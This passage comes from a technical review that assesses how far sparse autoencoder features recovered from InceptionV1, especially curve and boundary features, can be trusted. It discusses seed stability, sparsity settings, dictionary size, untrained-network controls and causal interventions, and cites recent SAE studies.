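An intervention could show whether the subspace is a better unit than the neurons. Goodfire's researchers changed the images produced by SDXL, an image generator, by moving activations inside its blocks, but their account of the InceptionV1 block describes no such experiment. One could show the network a curve, replace the block's contribution with its contribution for the same curve rotated by 30 degrees, and compare the response of mixed4a with its response to a real rotated curve. As a baseline, one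 could replace only the contribution of the ten curve neurons. If replacing the whole block's contribution matched the real response more closely, especially in the gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations, the block would contain an orientation signal that mixed4a uses and the ten neurons lack.

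## How far the recovered features can be trusted

The curve features of mixed3b are easier to check than most, because the Circuits researchers had already described the neurons that some of them match. Most other SAE features in InceptionV1 have no such reference, so judging them depends on knowing how reliable SAEs are in general. Most of the evidence on that comes from language models and newer vision models.

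### Retraining from a different seed

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

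Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, another language model. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Coherent examples, like those Gorton shows for her features, are therefore weak evidence that a second SAE would learn the same features.

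SAEs trained on vision models also vary between runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared four runs on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.71 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. They read a value around 0.5 as a sign that about half the features survive retraining while the rest are replaced by perpendicular ones. But the average would be the same if every feature had shifted somewhat. In Pythia, the similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, which supports the view that some features survive and others are replaced in that model.

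Three properties of Gorton's SAEs should make their features more stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds share more features when they use an L1 penalty, have smaller dictionaries or are trained for longer. The five SAEs in Gorton's main study each have at most 1,024 features and were trained with an L1 penalty on 5 billion vectors. The SAEs in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* use TopK and have 8,192 features or more, so they are probably less stable.

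The advantage of L1 over TopK is disputed. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out that Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activation vectors. With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was close to that of the reference SAE, but only 2 per cent of the features matched features in the reference SAE under a strict criterion. With 50 million vectors, 29 per cent of the features matched.

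Gorton reused about 12 million different vectors per layer hundreds of times. Her layers are much narrower than Gemma's and may need less data, so these percentages don't apply to them. But even if she had reported a low reconstruction error, that would not have shown her features were reproducible.

### A proposed remedy and its weakness

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE to make features more stable. It builds each feature direction as a weighted average of typical activation vectors, which are the centres of clusters in the data. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from this average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 and reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE.

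Brzozowski and Chung traced this stability to how the dictionary is initialised. Every archetypal run uses the same cluster centres as its initial dictionary, so the runs' dictionaries are identical before training. When the researchers initialised an ordinary TopK SAE the same way and trained it on DINOv2's activations for pictures of rabbits, the average cosine distance between runs fell from 0.433 to 0.068, below the archetypal SAE's 0.243.

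The researchers also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts, this time on Pythia 160M. The distance between two runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this experiment. The tests cover only one class of images and one layer of a language model, and the constraint might help in other settings.

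Their main objection still holds, because agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. If someone trained two SAEs on mixed3b from the same cluster centres, the curve features would probably peak at the same orientations whether or not the network favoured them.

### What instability would mean for curve features

In GPT-2, a language model, the features that change between runs seem to matter less than the others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer and recorded how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, but many reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did.

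Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often. The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but the subspaces they occupied were similar. The researchers concluded that SAEs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. This would fit the view that curve features are arbitrary slices of a continuous manifold.

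The usual similarity threshold of 0.7 is too lenient to test whether curve features keep their positions between runs. In a ring of curve neurons with tuning curves 20 degrees wide, which roughly reproduces InceptionV1's measured responses, curves 24 degrees apart produce activation vectors with a similarity of 0.70. A feature whose direction follows these responses could therefore shift by 24 degrees and still count as the same feature. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, a feature midway between two neurons' peaks would be only 18 degrees from each, so it could move to either peak and still pass the test. Comparing the peak orientations directly would be a better test.

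A second difficulty is that activations in InceptionV1 are never negative after the ReLU, which can make unrelated directions look similar. For example, two long vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0, but taking the absolute value of every number raises it to about 0.64.

Brzozowski and Chung found a milder version of this in DINOv2. The average similarity between cluster centres was 0.30, and it disappeared when they subtracted the mean activation. An SAE's offset can absorb much of the mean, so the effect on Gorton's features may be small. Comparing randomly paired features would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

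### The wrong level of sparsity

An SAE that is too sparse can also consistently give the wrong features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in an experiment with 50 artificial features. They also ran a smaller experiment with five features, of which an average of two were active at a time. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it to use only 1.8 features on average, and training moved it away from that solution and mixed the features together.

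When features mixed, one acquired a positive share of another if the two often occurred together, and a negative share if they rarely did. Since left and right curves probably rarely occur together, an overly sparse SAE might give a left-curve feature negative weights on neurons that detect right curves. The decoder weights would show this, but Gorton's measure of how features spread across branches excludes negative weights.

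The effects of starting with too much sparsity are also hard to undo. When the researchers raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11, the SAE still learned many incorrect features, unlike when they lowered L0 to 11 from a higher value.

They also tested their approach on Gemma-2-2b. The SAE's features worked best for simple classification tasks at the same L0 where feature directions overlapped least. They concluded that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. Gorton's L1 test on mixed3b/n/359 can't show whether her SAEs are also too sparse. Bozoukov set k to 32 for all five mixed4 layers, though the right k may differ between layers.

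Tests on artificial data also show that an SAE with an L1 penalty can reconstruct its input almost perfectly while recovering the true features badly. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) packed 256 features into 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average. None of the 200 trained SAEs recovered the full set. For a typical true feature, the closest learned direction had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. The share of dictionary entries active at once was 10 to 28 times the share of true features active at once.

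These conditions are demanding. The features are much more crowded than in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger experiment, which had 50 features in 100 dimensions, and a feature counted as recovered only if its similarity reached 0.95. Plascencia's SAEs also lacked some common aids, such as methods for reviving dead features. Doubling the dictionary raised the share of recovered features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, so better settings might help further.

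Gorton's SAE for mixed3b didn't fail this completely, since some of its features closely match known curve neurons. But when a neuron represents almost nothing besides one feature, that feature has little interference from others and should be among the easiest to recover. Recovering such features is weaker evidence that the SAE can recover features that share many neurons, which are the ones researchers need an SAE to find.

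### The size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries add information that smaller ones miss, but they also add combinations of existing features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) examined both effects in GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A feature that lowered the error supplied information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raised it mostly duplicated information already there.

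A single SAE feature can combine several simpler concepts. A second SAE, trained on the feature directions of the first, split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Sparsity encourages such combinations. For instance, six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes separately, but a dictionary with nine entries, one for each colour and shape pair, can represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two.

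The fur-specific boundary feature in mixed3b could be a similar combination of "boundary" and "fur". Running a second SAE on the mixed3b dictionary could check for this directly. Gorton's main study used a single expansion factor for each layer, so it does not show how the features would change with dictionary size.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set of "atoms". If the sparsity is right, an SAE should recover the most common atoms first, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones.

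They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had matches in every larger SAE. Narrower features replaced some general ones in medium-sized SAEs, but the general ones returned in the largest SAEs.

The same experiment on mixed3b could help settle whether the curve features are slices. If the network represents a fixed set of orientations, the peaks should stay put as the dictionary grows. If orientation is continuous, larger dictionaries should move the peaks and divide the circle more finely, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' experiments with artificial circles. For boundaries, if the atomic theory is right, a large enough dictionary should contain both the general feature and the fur-specific one, and the general feature should also fire for furry boundaries.

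### Untrained networks and random directions

Interpretable features would be less impressive if an untrained network also produced them. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models can yield features with plausible automatic descriptions. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept SAE directions near their random starting values, and that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

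Both results mean that a plausible description is not enough to show that a feature reflects what the network learned. They do not show that trained SAEs find nothing real, because structure in the input can survive an untrained network, and an evaluation may be too easy to separate good dictionaries from poor ones.

One control for InceptionV1 would be to train an SAE on a copy of the network with random weights. If a blind judge found its features as coherent as those from the trained network, the examples in Gorton's paper would be much weaker evidence. The curve features that match known neurons would be less affected, because researchers have studied the weights that produce those neurons' responses.

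A random direction is a useful control for the gap-filling features. Suppose two curve neurons peak 36 degrees apart, and each neuron's response falls to half its maximum about 24 degrees from its peak. A direction that weights them equally has a single peak halfway between them, with no SAE involved, and its response falls to half its maximum about 37 degrees from that peak. An SAE feature as narrowly tuned as a neuron would therefore differ from this sum, although the feature's threshold could account for some of the difference.

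Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, provide a ready-made test of orientation tuning, which they applied to vision transformers, a newer type of image model. They showed each model striped patterns at 36 orientations and measured how strongly each unit preferred one of them. They then shuffled the orientation labels many times and counted a unit as selective if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles gave a preference at least as strong. They tested both SAE features and the model's original coordinates, so the two could be compared directly.

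The same comparison would work for mixed3b, with curves instead of stripes and a full turn instead of a half turn. Among 768 features with no real preference, about 38 would pass by chance. The test has the same limitation as the noise control for Goodfire's curve block, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any mixture of curve neurons would have. Random directions through the layer would be a stricter baseline.

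### When pictures and examples mislead

Even a stable feature can be misread. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) warn that feature visualisation can produce unrealistic or misleading images. They add, citing Geirhos and colleagues (2024), that the method cannot confirm whether the pictured pattern drives the model's behaviour.

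This seems to contradict the Circuits researchers, who valued feature visualisation because it establishes a causal link, but the two groups mean different causal links. An optimised picture shows what makes the neuron or feature fire, but not how that firing affects the rest of the network.

Hand-picked test images can mislead too. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. They searched DINOv2 for an equivalent and found a feature that fired on the same Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

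Drawn curves carry the same risk. The 2020 study found a neuron in mixed4a that looked like a curve detector on synthetic images but responded to the tops of cups and pans in photographs. Gorton's evidence for her gap-filling features comes from drawn curves. Examining photographs at every level of activation would show whether any of those features behave like that neuron.

The choice of training data may also make features look cleaner. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activation vectors far from those already chosen, which shifts training towards large vectors. In 79 per cent of comparisons across three language models, this method produced features whose automatic descriptions predicted their activity better. But reconstruction was worse, especially with little data.

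Gorton favoured positions with large activations, and Bozoukov used only the ten largest vectors from each image. Their sampling methods differ from the one in the experiment, so the effect may not be the same. Still, their methods could have produced more legible features but represented faint or ordinary activations less well.

A fair comparison with neurons would need to include images that do not activate the feature or neuron. Paulo and Belrose did this for text by testing each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. For InceptionV1, one person could describe a random sample of neurons and features, and another could use the descriptions to predict which photographs activate each one, without knowing which descriptions belong to neurons. This test would penalise descriptions that are too broad, such as "boundary" for a feature that does not activate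 on furry boundaries.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Stevens and colleagues tested their interpretations of features in CLIP and DINOv2 by changing a chosen feature and comparing the model's output before and after. To make the change, they encoded an activation vector with the SAE, recorded the reconstruction error, changed the feature's value, reconstructed the vector and added the error back.

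Suppose an SAE reconstructs the vector (3.2, 4.1) as (3, 4), using only a hatching feature. The error is (0.2, 0.1). Setting the feature to zero leaves a reconstruction of (0, 0), and adding the error gives (0.2, 0.1). Without adding the error, the change in the output could come partly from losing information that the SAE failed to capture, not just from removing the hatching.

The researchers report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species as expected. In a task that labels every part of an image, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. These experiments are much better evidence of a feature's role than photographs alone. They also show that SAE features in vision models can help control what a model does.

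Causal tests are best at showing that a direction matters, but they don't prove that a feature is the model's own unit. If the model represents wet and dry sand separately, ablating a single SAE feature that combines them could still remove sand from the output. Interventions could also work well on arbitrary slices of a continuous property, because pushing activations along a slice moves them towards a particular value of that property. Comparisons across seeds and dictionary sizes are better at showing whether a feature's boundaries are arbitrary.

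The results also come from transformers and tasks where the effect is easy to describe. The effect of removing one curve orientation from mixed3b would be harder to see.

### Checks on the InceptionV1 features

Gorton tested curve features on synthetic images, sampled photographs from the whole range of activation and varied the L1 coefficient. These precautions are useful, but each covers only part of her results. She used the synthetic images only for curves, sampled photographs only for selected features, and compared L1 coefficients using three features associated with one neuron. She found counterparts of those three features in all three SAEs, which is modest evidence of stability. She doesn't specify whether the SAEs started from different seeds.

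Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports a systematic comparison across seeds, a control with an untrained network or a blind comparison with neurons. The researchers describe no experiment that changes an early-vision feature, a mixed4 feature or the curve block in *Structuring Sparsity* by itself and measures the effect on later layers.

Independent replication is also limited. Bozoukov worked on later layers, so his features can't confirm those that Gorton found in early vision. The SAE features plotted in *Structuring Sparsity* may come from Gorton's SAE, in which case they aren't a second test either.

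Replicating small SAEs takes little compute. But Gorton's paper doesn't report the scale of the activations or the L0, so a researcher working from it alone would have to try a range of L1 coefficients and couldn't tell which one reproduced the sparsity of the original SAEs.
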